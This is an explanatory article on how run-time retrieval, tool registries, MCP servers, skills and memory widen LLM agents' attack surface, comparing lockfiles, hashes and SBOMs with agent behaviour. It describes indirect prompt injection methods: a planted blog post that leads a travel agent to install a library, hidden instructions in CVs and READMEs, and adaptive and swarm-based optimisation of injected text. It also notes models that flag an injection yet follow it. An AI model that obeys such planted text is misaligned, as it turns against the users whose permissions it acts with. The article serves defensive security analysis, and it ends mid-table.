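# How run-time retrieval and tool use change the attack surface of LLM agents

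## What software fixes before release and what an LLM agent gathers while running

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model generates a request for an action, a program carries it out through a tool (such as a web search, a file editor or a payment service), and the result becomes part of the model's input for the next step. People use agents to write software, handle mail and book travel. An agent's behaviour depends partly on code its developers shipped and partly on material it gathers while running, such as web pages, stored notes and tool descriptions. Anyone who can write that material can influence the agent's behaviour.

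A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can feed something into it, change how it behaves, or extract data from it, according to the *attack surface* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency. Many of these points lie outside the code that a company writes itself. A dependency is a component that a program needs to work, usually one that somebody else maintains. The software supply chain is the route these components take to the running program, through their authors, the machines that build them, and the registries that distribute them. An attacker who cannot break into a company may be able to alter a library that the company installs. Software engineers have spent years building checks against this, and the checks work because someone can list the components before the program runs.

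### From a package name to one file

The developers of a small JavaScript web application list the packages they need in a manifest, which for the package manager npm is a file called package.json. Each entry usually gives a package's name and a range of acceptable versions. *The package-lock.json guide* uses the web framework Fastify with the range ^5.6.0, which allows any compatible release within major version 5, so a later install might fetch 5.7.0 or 5.8.1. Fastify's own dependencies also have version ranges. The manifest therefore fixes what the developers will accept, but not exactly which files npm will install.

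npm settles that question when it installs, and writes the outcome into a lockfile. For each package the lockfile holds the exact version, the address the file came from and a cryptographic hash of the file. It covers the full tree of dependencies, so that, according to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, later installs produce an identical tree even if newer releases have appeared in between. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one byte of the file changes the string, and for the stronger algorithms nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

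Pinning means recording the exact version or hash of a component and protecting the software by refusing anything that differs. npm's separate command for automated builds, npm ci, stops with an error if the manifest and the lockfile don't match, and it never rewrites either file. By default, npm version 12 also does not fetch dependencies from arbitrary web addresses or git repositories, and it blocks a package's installation scripts unless the project has approved them.

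A matching hash proves that a file is the same one somebody hashed earlier. If that file was already malicious, pinning keeps the malicious version in use. The protection also depends on who supplied the hash. By default, Python's installer, pip, doesn't check for remote tampering, and installing a package can run arbitrary code from it, as pip's *Secure installs* page warns. In the stricter hash-checking mode, the user keeps the expected hashes in a local file. pip then requires a hash for every package, including indirect dependencies, because an attacker could exploit a single unhashed one. The Python Package Index (PyPI), pip's default source, also puts hashes in its download links, but pip treats these only as protection against corrupted downloads. Anyone who can replace a file on the index may be able to replace its hash too.

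Digital signatures add information about origin. On PyPI, a signed statement called an attestation binds the hash of a release to an identity, such as one automated workflow in one code repository. A valid attestation shows that the file came from that identity and that nobody modified it after the build. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* gives the example of a package called sampleproject, attested by the repository pypa/sampleproject, and notes that the user must still decide whether to trust that repository. Signatures become more informative over several releases. If the next release carries the identity pypa/evil-sampleproject, or has no attestation, the user can notice the change. Python's newer lockfile format includes attestation data, and snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* says that one reason is to help detect such changes.

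The last of these instruments is the software bill of materials, or SBOM, a nested inventory of everything that makes up a piece of software. The current baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies from over a dozen countries. It calls for each component's name, version, producer, hash and dependency relationships, at every level of dependency, and a new SBOM for every version or update. The main use of an SBOM is to let operators look up which systems contain a library when someone discovers a vulnerability in it. An SBOM does not certify that its components are safe. A signature on it does not establish that the list is accurate or complete either, and CISA leaves those properties outside the scope of its minimum elements. An SBOM may also omit files that contain no code, which made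 sense for ordinary programs but is a poor fit for agents.

All these checks apply to build-time artifacts, the components that developers finalize before release: source code, library versions, container images (a program packaged with the software it needs to run) and, for AI systems, model weights. Each check compares what arrives with a record that a person or tool made beforehand.

### The agent loop

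An agent contains build-time artifacts like any other program, and all of the above applies to them. The difference begins with the context window, the single sequence of text that the model reads before each output. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved content and tool results together. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the company's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, describes how this sequence grows:

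1. The application sends the model the user's message and a set of tool descriptions. A tool description consists of a name, an explanatory text and a list of parameters.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments.
3. A program runs the operation. Usually this is the developer's application; for some tools, web search among them, it is software on Anthropic's servers.
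4. The program appends the request and the result to the conversation, and the model reads the whole of it again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model stops asking for tools.

The model requests tool calls but never executes anything. When a tool runs in the developer's application, the model receives the tool's description and results, but not its code. If the description misrepresents the code, the model has little evidence besides the results of what the code does. Each result joins the context window, so text returned in the second round can affect which tool the model requests in the third. When tools run on the vendor's side, Anthropic notes, several searches may take place before the developer's application receives a response.

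An inference-time dependency is anything the agent fetches or chooses while running that affects what it does ("inference" means running a trained model). These dependencies reach the agent by several routes.

Retrieval means searching the web or a private document collection and placing the results in the context window. To search a private collection, the system often converts the documents and the query into lists of numbers and selects the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. Developers choose the collection and the search method, but not which passages are retrieved.

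Memory is a store that persists across sessions. The agent writes notes to it, or the surrounding program saves records of past tasks, and later sessions retrieve them. Text saved during one task can therefore affect a different task weeks later, when the page it came from may no longer exist.

An agent may have a few fixed tools written by its own developers, or many tools supplied by third parties. Either way, the system has to match a need stated in words, such as "find a cheaper room", to a particular tool. This step is called capability resolution, and it is probabilistic when a model or a similarity score determines the choice. By contrast, a package manager that installs from a lockfile either gets the same file for the same entry every time or returns an error.

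The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard through which agents discover and call tools on separate servers. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A host application, such as a chat program, opens one client for each server, and the server supplies tools, prompts and data. Servers can be local processes or remote services, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. Remote servers matter more here because their operators can change what a tool does without the agent's developers releasing anything. The July 2026 revision of the standard stops lists of tools from varying between connections, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This makes it easier for two users to compare what a server offers them, but the list can still change over time.

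People find such servers through directories called registries. The official registry, still in preview according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* page, holds metadata about publicly accessible servers. Under the moderation process described at its launch in September 2025, community members flag entries that contain malicious code or impersonate a legitimate service, and maintainers then block and remove those entries (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Because removal comes after publication, it doesn't protect users who connected in the meantime.

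Agent skills are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for them. The central file, SKILL.md, explains in ordinary language when to use the skill and how to build the command that runs it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, give the example of a calculator skill whose documented command has a blank where the expression goes. The agent fills the blank from the user's request or from content it has read. The host program then runs the command with the user's privileges and inserts the output into the context window. In March 2026, Li, Guo and colleagues collected all 48,682 skills, by 17,130 authors, on ClawHub, the largest public skill marketplace. Of these, 44.3% contained executable code and the rest were entirely prose.

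Skills have features of both software fixed before release and material an agent gathers while running. They are packages with authors and a registry, so engineers could pin and sign them much as they do libraries. But Li and colleagues observe that authors publish them without the lockfiles, automatic dependency updates and pre-release checks that mature package ecosystems rely on. Because a bill of materials is allowed to omit non-code files, it might not list a skill made only of prose, even though the skill's text can direct the agent just as a script would.

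### A trip to Berlin

*SoK* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026), a survey, argues that agents shift the attack surface from build-time artifacts to inference-time dependencies, and illustrates this with a hypothetical agent that books travel. A company's agent has to book a flight to a conference in Berlin and a hotel nearby. It searches the web for "Berlin conference hotels" and finds a blog post that says a certain hotel gives a corporate discount through an external API (an interface that programs can call). The post also suggests a Python library, which the agent downloads and runs.

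This takes only a few rounds of the loop. The model requests a search, and the results join the context window. It reads the post, then requests an installation command, which the application runs because it is built to carry out the model's requests. An attacker would only have needed to publish a blog post and a package, which anyone can do, without touching the agent's source code, the model's weights or the company's servers.

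The earlier checks do little to protect against that library. It isn't in the agent's lockfile, because nobody at the company had heard of it when they deployed the agent. With its default settings, pip doesn't check the package for tampering, and installation may run code from the package, so damage could occur before the agent first uses the library. A valid signature would show that the package came from its publisher, who might also be the blogger. An SBOM generated at release would not list the library. Hash-checking mode is the exception. If the company had enforced it, pip would have refused any package without a locally recorded hash, limiting the agent to libraries that someone had listed in advance. That limit is workable for an agent that books travel, but harder to live with for one whose job is to write new software.

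Anyone can compute a hash of the blog post, but unlike with the library, there is no expected hash to compare it with, because the search was not meant to return a particular page.

| Component | When the company could know of it | What it could check the component against |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Before deployment | A version name, or a hash if the company holds the weights |
| Agent program and its libraries | Before deployment | Lockfile, hashes, signatures, SBOM |
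| Developer's instructions and built-in tool descriptions | Before deployment | The developers' own reviewed copy |
| Employee's request | At the start of the run | The employee's login |
| Search results and blog post | During the run | No earlier record |
| Discount API | During the run | No earlier record, unless the hotel is already a supplier |
| Suggested library and its dependencies | During the run | A publisher's signature, if one exists |
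| Output of the library | During the run | No earlier record |

Governments have begun to extend the bill of materials towards the lower half of this table. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for an SBOM for AI. These include models with hashes of their weights, datasets, and a description of how data flows through the system, with external APIs and "web grounding" (drawing on web content to support an answer) among the examples. A bill in this form would show that the travel agent searches the web and could name the services it was built to call, but it could not list the blog post. Knowing that the channel exists would help a buyer decide what the agent should have permission to do, but the buyer would not learn what will come through it.

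The example also depends on which tools the company gave the agent. If the agent had no tool for installing software, the same post could only mislead it about a discount, though it might still book the wrong hotel as a result.

A model that only generates text may well repeat the post's recommendation, including the library, but the result is a bad answer on a screen. Anthropic points out that a model can describe sending an email or updating a record, but only a tool can do it. Without tools, as Granados puts it, the user becomes the model's hands and carries out the suggested steps one by one. Some users would install the package, but they would first see its name and could look it up or question why a hotel discount requires a Python library. In an agent, the same output is a request that a program executes within moments. Yang and colleagues describe the consequence of one poisoned piece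 of data as a compromised operational state, because the data now steers tool use and planning and can persist in memory after the session ends. An agent's exposure depends on its design. For example, an agent that pauses for approval before every installation gives the user the same chance to check the package, provided they read what they approve.

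## How security analyses describe the change

The blog post in the Berlin example contains no code, but it can determine which program the agent installs. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described this kind of attack, in which the attacker places instructions in content that the system will read rather than in the user's message. They named it indirect prompt injection and compared its effect to arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's machine.

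The analogy explains why a web page belongs in a security analysis. A conventional travel program might extract a hotel's price from the same post, and a false price would produce a false total. Short of a bug, the post could not make that program send an email, because the developers decided in advance what the program does with a price. But any sentence in the post may affect which tool an agent calls next. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a processor carries out every valid instruction it receives, while a model may not follow a planted one.

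Yang and colleagues, whose survey supplied the Berlin example, use the phrase "context is code" to apply the same idea to everything an agent takes in during a run.

### Stochastic dependency resolution

In dependency resolution, a package manager turns a name and a version range into a particular file. In February 2026, Yang and colleagues called the agent's counterpart "stochastic dependency resolution". An agent assembles its dependencies at run time, based on how well a text or tool seems to match the need, so two runs of the same request may use different pages and tools. They contrast this with Python's "import numpy", which they say resolves to one specific binary hash before deployment, though this is true only of projects that pin their dependencies.

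The survey compares the two kinds of supply chain on five points:

| Feature | Conventional software | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time of resolution | Build or deployment | Run time |
| Kind of dependency | Libraries and binaries | Data in the context window, APIs, tools |
| Topology | Directed and acyclic | Cyclic |
| Attack surface | Code vulnerabilities | Manipulation of meaning |
| Upstream source | Verified vendor | Information sources found at run time |

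When an agent resolves its dependencies at run time, there is no point at which someone could inspect the complete set. The survey also extends the term "dependency" to plain data, which is reasonable given how the agent loop works.

Topology means the shape of the network that connects suppliers and users. In conventional software, it is usually a directed acyclic graph, in which components flow from library authors to applications and never back. An agent can create a cycle by writing to a wiki or code repository that it or another agent later reads, so one poisoned input may keep returning. Conventional software also has a few cycles, such as when developers build a compiler with an earlier version of itself.

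The table draws the contrasts in attack surface and upstream source too sharply. An attacker can publish a malicious package under a name one letter away from a popular one and rely on a typing mistake, without needing a code vulnerability. Anyone can publish packages on npm or PyPI, not only verified vendors. The column for conventional software describes carefully managed projects, and many real projects are managed less carefully.

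Yang and colleagues divide an agent's dependencies into a data supply chain and a tool supply chain. The data supply chain determines what information the agent works from, and they sort attacks on it by how long the effect lasts. Text that reaches only the context window stops affecting the agent when the session ends. Indirect prompt injection usually works this way, as do attacks that fill the context with hundreds of invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, until the model continues the pattern. Text that reaches a document collection or the agent's memory can also affect later sessions.

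The tool supply chain determines what the agent can do. The survey models it as three operations, here in slightly simplified notation:

- Discovery: resolve(intent) → tool identifier
- Implementation: load(tool identifier) → running code
- Invocation: invoke(tool, arguments, credentials and resources) → (output, side effects)

In the Berlin case, the agent resolves the wish for a discount to the name of a library (discovery), installs that library (loading), and runs it with whatever credentials the agent holds (invocation). An attacker can interfere with any of these operations. They can corrupt discovery by adding text ε to a tool's description or to a page the agent retrieves, so that resolve(intent + ε) returns the attacker's tool. A correctly chosen tool may still load a malicious dependency, and a sound tool can do harm if it receives bad arguments or more authority than the task needs.

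A tool is safe to use only if four properties hold. It must be the one its identifier names (identity integrity), it must suit the stated need (semantic binding), its code must be uncorrupted (implementation integrity), and it must stay within the authority granted to it (authority bounding). Older software has mechanisms for three of these. Signatures and lockfiles address identity and implementation integrity, while operating systems and sandboxes restrict authority. Package managers have no counterpart to semantic binding, because the developer judges whether a library suits the purpose before requesting it.

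### An attacker who changes only the surroundings

The attacker in this framework does not tamper with the model's weights, the developer's instructions or the hosting infrastructure. Yang and colleagues call this attacker the man-in-the-environment, by analogy with the man-in-the-middle, who intercepts messages between two parties. Encryption prevents a man-in-the-middle from altering a web page in transit, but it does not help when the attacker publishes the page, because the page then arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it.

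An attacker can act as a supplier by posting malicious text on wikis, forums or code repositories, or by listing a deceptive tool in a registry. The attack has no effect until an agent retrieves this material. The attacker may want to divert the agent from its task without setting off any safeguard, to extract information, or to have the agent republish the malicious text elsewhere. The attack is easy to start, but the attacker can't be sure which agents will find the material, or when.

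This definition of a man-in-the-environment excludes some important attackers, such as someone who breaks into a vendor's code repository and rewrites an agent's instructions before release. The agent may misbehave in much the same way after either attack.

The survey includes no experiments of its own. The attack success rates it cites, from 70% to 98%, come from other teams' tests on different targets. These rates show that particular attacks worked under particular conditions, but they can't establish how much of the total risk now arises at run time.

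The two versions of the survey give different impressions of current defences. In one, Yang and colleagues review existing defences layer by layer and state that delimiters, labels marking where outside text begins and ends, neutralise worms such as Morris II, an experimental prompt that spread between email assistants. The version listed at the ICLR 2026 conference opens more pessimistically, stating that because agent outputs can return as inputs, failures can reinforce themselves in ways that isolated defences cannot effectively mitigate. The pessimistic assessment is easier to defend, because a delimiter is more text in the same context window and the survey offers no test of delimiters against an attacker who expects them. The optimistic version's claim about delimiters is also hard to reconcile with its statements elsewhere that only aligning the model's reasoning can stop such worms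 and that existing defences are point mitigations with a fundamental limitation.

In place of those defences, the survey proposes a "zero-trust" design that treats all retrieved content as untrusted. A verified registry would replace the model's guess about which tool to use. The surrounding program would track untrusted text and block it from triggering actions such as sending an email until someone approves. A separate supervising model would review each tool call before it runs. According to the survey, the registry would mathematically guarantee a tool's identity. Cryptography can get close to that, but a signature cannot show whether the tool suits the need. This problem of semantic binding remains unless people choose the tools in advance.

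### Shipped components and loaded components

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit whose ranked lists of security risks many companies use as checklists. It draws a similar line between two entries on different lists. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, from the 2025 list for LLM applications, deals mostly with models and what goes into them: pre-trained models with hidden backdoors, poisoned datasets, outdated libraries, and adapters, which are small add-on files that modify a model's behaviour. It recommends mostly build-time defences, including SBOMs, signatures and file hashes.

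In December 2025 OWASP released a separate list for agents. Its fourth entry, ASI04, covers agentic supply chain vulnerabilities. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, ties this entry to networks of tools and agents that connect through MCP or A2A (Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to communicate), where attackers can poison components at run time.

The public draft of *ASI04* distinguishes this category from LLM03, which covers static corruption of training data, model weights and related files. ASI04 covers the tools, prompts, plug-ins and other agents that an agent loads, swaps or shares while it runs, without any central body vouching for them. The draft's slogan is that security depends on "what actually runs" rather than on what the manifest declares.

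OWASP's LLM03 and ASI04 entries overlap. LLM03 describes platforms that can download an adapter and apply it to a model already in service, which is run-time loading. Its examples also include a model operator who changes the privacy terms so that customers' data is used for training unless they opt out, which no check before release could catch. Cox (2026), in *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten*, quotes the final text of ASI04 as covering both static and dynamic components, including model weights and datasets. OWASP's contributors have not always classified incidents the same way. The draft of *ASI04* lists the compromise of Amazon Q, a coding assistant that shipped with an attacker's prompt inside an official release, as a supply chain attack, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as their example of tool misuse.

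OWASP's category is also narrower than the supply chain in the survey. OWASP puts a web page with hidden instructions under ASI01, agent goal hijack, and a corrupted memory under ASI06. This division helps a company assign responsibilities, but the Berlin attack would fall into both the goal hijack and supply chain categories within a few rounds of the loop. It would be a goal hijack when the agent reads instructions in the post and a supply chain compromise when it installs the library. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) finds package management scenarios in all ten of OWASP's agentic categories. A look-alike MCP server, for instance, is an attack on names, registries and metadata at once.

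OWASP still maintains a list of risks for LLM applications alongside its list for agents. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the application list in August and mapped its risks to the agentic list. Supply chain risk now ranks fourth in the application list, behind prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

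### Build-time checks, repeated at run time

If the main change is timing, the obvious response is to keep the old guarantees and verify them again while the agent runs. The draft of *ASI04* therefore tells organisations to establish conventional supply chain hygiene first, then re-check signatures, hashes and SBOMs throughout operation instead of only at installation. Velida, in *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, quotes a control from the final version that extends pinning to prompts, tools and configuration files, and rolls back automatically if a hash changes.

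Velida works through these controls on Biotrackr, a chat agent that retrieves a user's activity, sleep, weight and food records. Velida defined the agent's twelve tools in code and fixed its packages at exact versions. But the agent loads its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, from a cloud configuration service. Someone with access to that service could edit the prompt and change the agent's behavior after its next restart, without leaving a record in the project's commit history. Checking the prompt against a stored hash of the approved version at start-up would expose the edit.

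Run-time checking works well here because there is an approved original to compare against. It can't work as well for search results or for the health records that the tools return, which change every day. The program can still record what it receives. *Agentic AI and the Software Supply Chain* proposes a "Context Bill of Materials" for tracking dependencies at run time. Such a record could help an investigator after an incident, but the agent could not use it to decide beforehand whether to believe a page.

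The survey's recommendations for tools mostly depend on earlier approval. Yang and colleagues propose allowlists for discovering tools and signed SBOMs for loading them, and both require someone to have approved something in advance. They also propose tracking untrusted text, which goes further because it restricts what the text can cause even if no one has seen it before.

Cox argues that controls such as allowlists, tool limits and human review are either impossible in large deployments or remove the system's autonomy, leaving an ordinary software workflow. Biotrackr is a counterexample to the claim about autonomy. Its developer chose the twelve tools, but the model still decides which to call and with what arguments, which is enough autonomy to answer questions about sleep. Cox's objection is stronger for research and coding agents, which are useful largely because they can work with material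 that nobody selected in advance.

### Older programs that load code while running

Web browsers have had a live supply chain for decades, although Cox describes that of agents as "virtually unprecedented" in software. A web page can direct the browser to fetch a script from an advertising or analytics company each time somebody opens the page. That script runs with the page's privileges and can fetch further scripts, so the site's owner may not know every script that runs. As a partial remedy, the page can state a script's expected hash, and the browser will refuse a file that doesn't match, though this is impractical for scripts the supplier changes often. The site can also restrict the addresses from which scripts may come.

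Floating versions are another precedent. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* describes the case of colors.js, a small JavaScript library whose developer released a sabotaged version in 2022. Projects with loose version ranges picked it up automatically. In 2016, removing a tiny package called left-pad from npm broke thousands of builds within hours.

Plug-ins are an equally familiar risk, and the makers of agent platforms are repeating old mistakes with them. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* counts 238 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) for the agent platform OpenClaw between February and early April 2026. In some of these cases, a malicious skill archive could write files outside its intended folder, a well-known flaw in programs that unpack archives. In another, OpenClaw loaded any plug-in it found in the current project, so a user who copied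 someone's repository and started the agent there would run that person's code. Engineers know how to fix such flaws. The concern predates agents even in OWASP's work on language models, where *LLM05*, an earlier version of the supply chain entry, warned that plug-ins bring their own vulnerabilities.

According to the same article, the main differences are speed and oversight. People used to slow the damage by reviewing installations, noticing broken builds and pinning versions, but agents install and run packages before anyone looks, often with broader permissions than a developer has. The difference is one of degree, because automated build systems also install packages with nobody watching, which is how a sabotaged release could spread in 2022. npm now blocks installation scripts by default, which protects agents as much as people, provided the agents cannot approve the scripts themselves.

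Selection by meaning is newer, although developers have always chosen libraries partly by their descriptions, and attackers have written descriptions to mislead them. In starjacking, for example, a package's metadata falsely claims a connection to a popular code repository to borrow its reputation. An agent makes this choice during the task, perhaps thousands of times a day, and the attacker can tune a description against the same model the agent uses. Traditional plug-in systems match on declared names or types, so a persuasive description doesn't help the attacker at that step.

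In SQL injection, an earlier example of data acting as instructions, text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the text to the database separately. A language model reads commands and data in a single sequence, and nothing inside the model guarantees that it will keep them separate. As a result, files that were harmless to earlier software become relevant to security. A package's README file is documentation, and security tools seldom inspect it for malicious content, but *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* describes how hidden instructions in a README can redirect an agent that retrieves it. A package can contain such instructions even if it is correctly signed and matches its pinned hash.

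The claim that agents pose a new security problem because nobody can list their dependencies in advance is the weakest of the usual claims to novelty, since chains of advertising scripts have the same property. But a website's owner can usually restrict scripts to a short list of permitted sources without breaking the site, while an agent that researches unfamiliar questions has to read pages from sources its developers never considered. The cause of a failure is also harder to find in an agent, because a log may record every page that entered the context window but not which of them changed the model's choice.

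### Whether the surface has moved or grown

Run-time retrieval and tool use give attackers new ways to attack an agent, but attackers can still tamper with its build-time artifacts before release. *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* describes the change as an addition, in which the assistants bring new components and vulnerabilities into the existing supply chain and can themselves be compromised. Yang and colleagues instead describe a shift from build-time artifacts to inference-time dependencies, and in one version they call for security practice to "shift entirely" to the run-time supply chain. Taken literally, this goes too far, because the build-time risks remain. Attackers may still have shifted their effort toward run time, but only records of actual attacks can show whether they have.

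Coding agents also blur the boundary between build time and run time. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* describes an agent that responds to a failing build by regenerating the lockfile from loose version ranges, which can bring in a compromised release that the old lockfile would have kept out. If the developer accepts the change, the agent's run-time choice becomes a build-time artifact, because the new lockfile pins the compromised release and every later installation from it uses that version. Restricting the agent to `npm ci`, which never rewrites the lockfile, would prevent this failure, but the agent could then no longer repair a build whose lockfile is the problem.

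## Retrieved text that the model treats as instructions

When the travel agent fetches the blog post about Berlin hotels, the post joins everything else in the context window as tokens, the short pieces of text that a model works with. The program puts a marker before each part to show where it came from. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that only these markers distinguish the parts. The model processes the words of the post in the same way as the words of the request, and its tendency to tell them apart comes from training.

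Indirect prompt injection exploits this as follows:

1. The attacker writes instructions into something an agent may fetch, such as a web page, an email or a shared document.
2. A user gives the agent an ordinary task. The agent requests a tool, and the result contains the attacker's text.
3. The program adds the result to the context window, marked as tool output.
4. The model computes its next output from the whole sequence. If the planted text has made a particular tool call the likeliest continuation, the model produces that call.
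5. The program carries out the call with whatever permissions the agent holds.

The agent fetches the text, joins it to the prompt and executes the model's output as the developers intended. The attack depends entirely on what the model outputs after reading the text. Getting the agent to fetch that text is a separate problem for the attacker. Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking in that the user is usually the victim, rather than an adversary trying to persuade the model to ignore its safety training.

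The attacker needs to know less about the agent than one might expect. The context window already holds the names of the tools and the format for calling them, so the planted text only has to steer the model towards using them. Hofer and colleagues write the attacker's task as a search. Let x_fixed be everything the attacker can't touch, x_adv the attacker's text, C the operation that places this text inside an email or page, and y* the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the x_adv that maximises

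P(y* | C(x_fixed, x_adv)),

the probability that the model produces y* given the combined input. Someone who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to the text would raise this probability. Someone who can only send queries has to try a text, look at the response and revise. On Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, revision by trial and error succeeded in 45.2% of cases and the calculated approach in only 24.1%, so keeping the weights secret is not much of a defence.

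An attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask can optimise one text over many tasks. Hofer and colleagues found that such texts also worked on tasks they weren't tuned on. Texts tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so an attacker needs to tune on the target model or a similar one, which for a commercial model means paying for the queries. The attacker can do this from their own account, which leaves no logs for the victim to inspect.

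### No placeholder for untrusted text

The comparison with SQL injection works well except for the remedy. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. The command contains a placeholder where the text belongs, so the database never executes what the visitor typed.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the placeholders that keep data separate from instructions in SQL queries. He gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The recruiter thinks of the CV as data, but the model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, without distinguishing data from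 instructions. Training a model to favour instructions, marking untrusted passages and scanning for attacks are all attempts to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

The article proposes the "confused deputy" as a better comparison. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". The article therefore advises developers to accept that some risk will remain, use ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and give the model no more privilege than whoever wrote the text it is reading. Where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. David C fears a wave of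 breaches like the one caused by SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 after a decade in which websites adopted databases faster than they adopted the fix.

The argument rules out a guarantee, at least for current models, but it doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. A learned tendency that failed once in a hundred million attempts would satisfy most users, and much of engineering relies on components that are very reliable but not perfect. So the success rate of attacks matters, as does whether it stays low when attackers try to raise it.

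A web developer knows in advance which form fields hold data, but users often want an agent to act on what it reads, for example by following the installation steps in a README file. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a policy that lets tool output supply values for the agent's next step, such as a file path, but not instructions about what to do next. This works for an email search but less well for a README, whose purpose is to tell the reader what to do next. Even if all text were correctly labeled with its origin, the model would still have to judge which of a document's instructions fall within the user's request.

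### Training a model to rank its sources

Model developers usually try to make models less likely to obey retrieved text by training them to follow an instruction hierarchy. The hierarchy ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything that arrives through a tool. The training conversations include ones in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one, and the model is rewarded for outputs that follow the higher-ranked source. After enough examples, a model that is booking a hotel should continue with the booking when a web page tells it to do something else.

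*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes between defences that teach a model to keep instructions separate from data and defences that teach it to recognise attacks. OpenAI has added self-play, in which an attacking model called GPT-Red learns to write injections while the defending model trains against them. Other defences leave the model unchanged. Classifiers scan incoming text or outgoing actions, and some system designs limit what an agent can do after it has read untrusted content.

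A model that can recognise an injection when asked may still follow it while carrying out a task. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models on web pages that contained injections. Each model first classified a page as safe or attacked, then carried out a user's task on the same page in a separate run. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had classified the page as attacked. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 1.97%.

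### From fixed texts to attackers who revise

The first benchmarks planted fixed attack texts. The best known, AgentDojo (2024), simulates email, banking, travel and workplace chat. It pairs ordinary user tasks with malicious ones in more than 900 combinations, then checks the state of the simulated accounts to see whether, for example, money has moved. By mid-2025, according to Kurakin and colleagues, such fixed attacks no longer succeeded on the leading models.

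These results are weak evidence about real attackers, who can change a text that fails. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made this point in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) by testing twelve published defences. They had a language model rewrite the attack in response to each defence, which raised success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%, according to a summary by Kurakin and colleagues. The defences had blocked particular wordings. Another team used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model from scratch, using only whether each attempt succeeded, and successfully attacked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5.

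In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, human contestants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. They broke every model, including some with deployed defences, and produced over 8,000 successful attacks. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports these results, citing the organisers' paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). By autumn 2026, texts from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But this test replayed old attacks, so it was another fixed-text test, though much harder than AgentDojo.

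Reflection AI's report shows how far replay results can mislead. The company planted the same message impersonating the user throughout two sets of simulated tasks, based on AgentDojo and a successor. With no defensive prompt, the attack succeeded in 0% to 0.2% of episodes on three open-weight models from Chinese companies (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Reflection AI warns that the test measures resistance only to this fixed message, not to attackers who adapt. Google DeepMind published results for adaptive attacks on the same three models that month.

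### A swarm with 320 attempts

Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios from 249 invented tools in 53 domains. In one of them, a user asks the agent to arrange a tutoring session. The agent has tools for tutoring and unrelated tools for tracking health. The attacker's text is in the result of the last tutoring call, and the attack succeeds if the model's next step is to record a particular set of blood pressure and heart rate readings. The tool's name, every parameter and every number must exactly match the ones the attacker specified, and text values must match almost exactly.

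The researchers deliberately chose harmless goals, such as recording a heart rate. When a model refuses to send a password to a stranger, it may be prioritising the user's instructions over the web page's, or it may be refusing only because the request is harmful. A harmless goal rules out the second explanation. Kurakin and colleagues add that harmless steps can combine into a harmful whole. Administrators routinely list files, encrypt them and delete the originals, but together these steps can amount to ransomware. The experiment tested only single calls, and how often an attacker could string several together is unknown.

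The attacker was a group of sixteen agents in eight teams. Each agent could test up to 20 candidate texts on the target, for a total of up to 320 per scenario. The agents started from a collection of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model, posted notes on a shared board and looked up the best candidates so far. They could see what the target did but not its reasoning. The table gives the results with Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested, as the attacking model.

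| Target model | Scenarios resisted within 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted at the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
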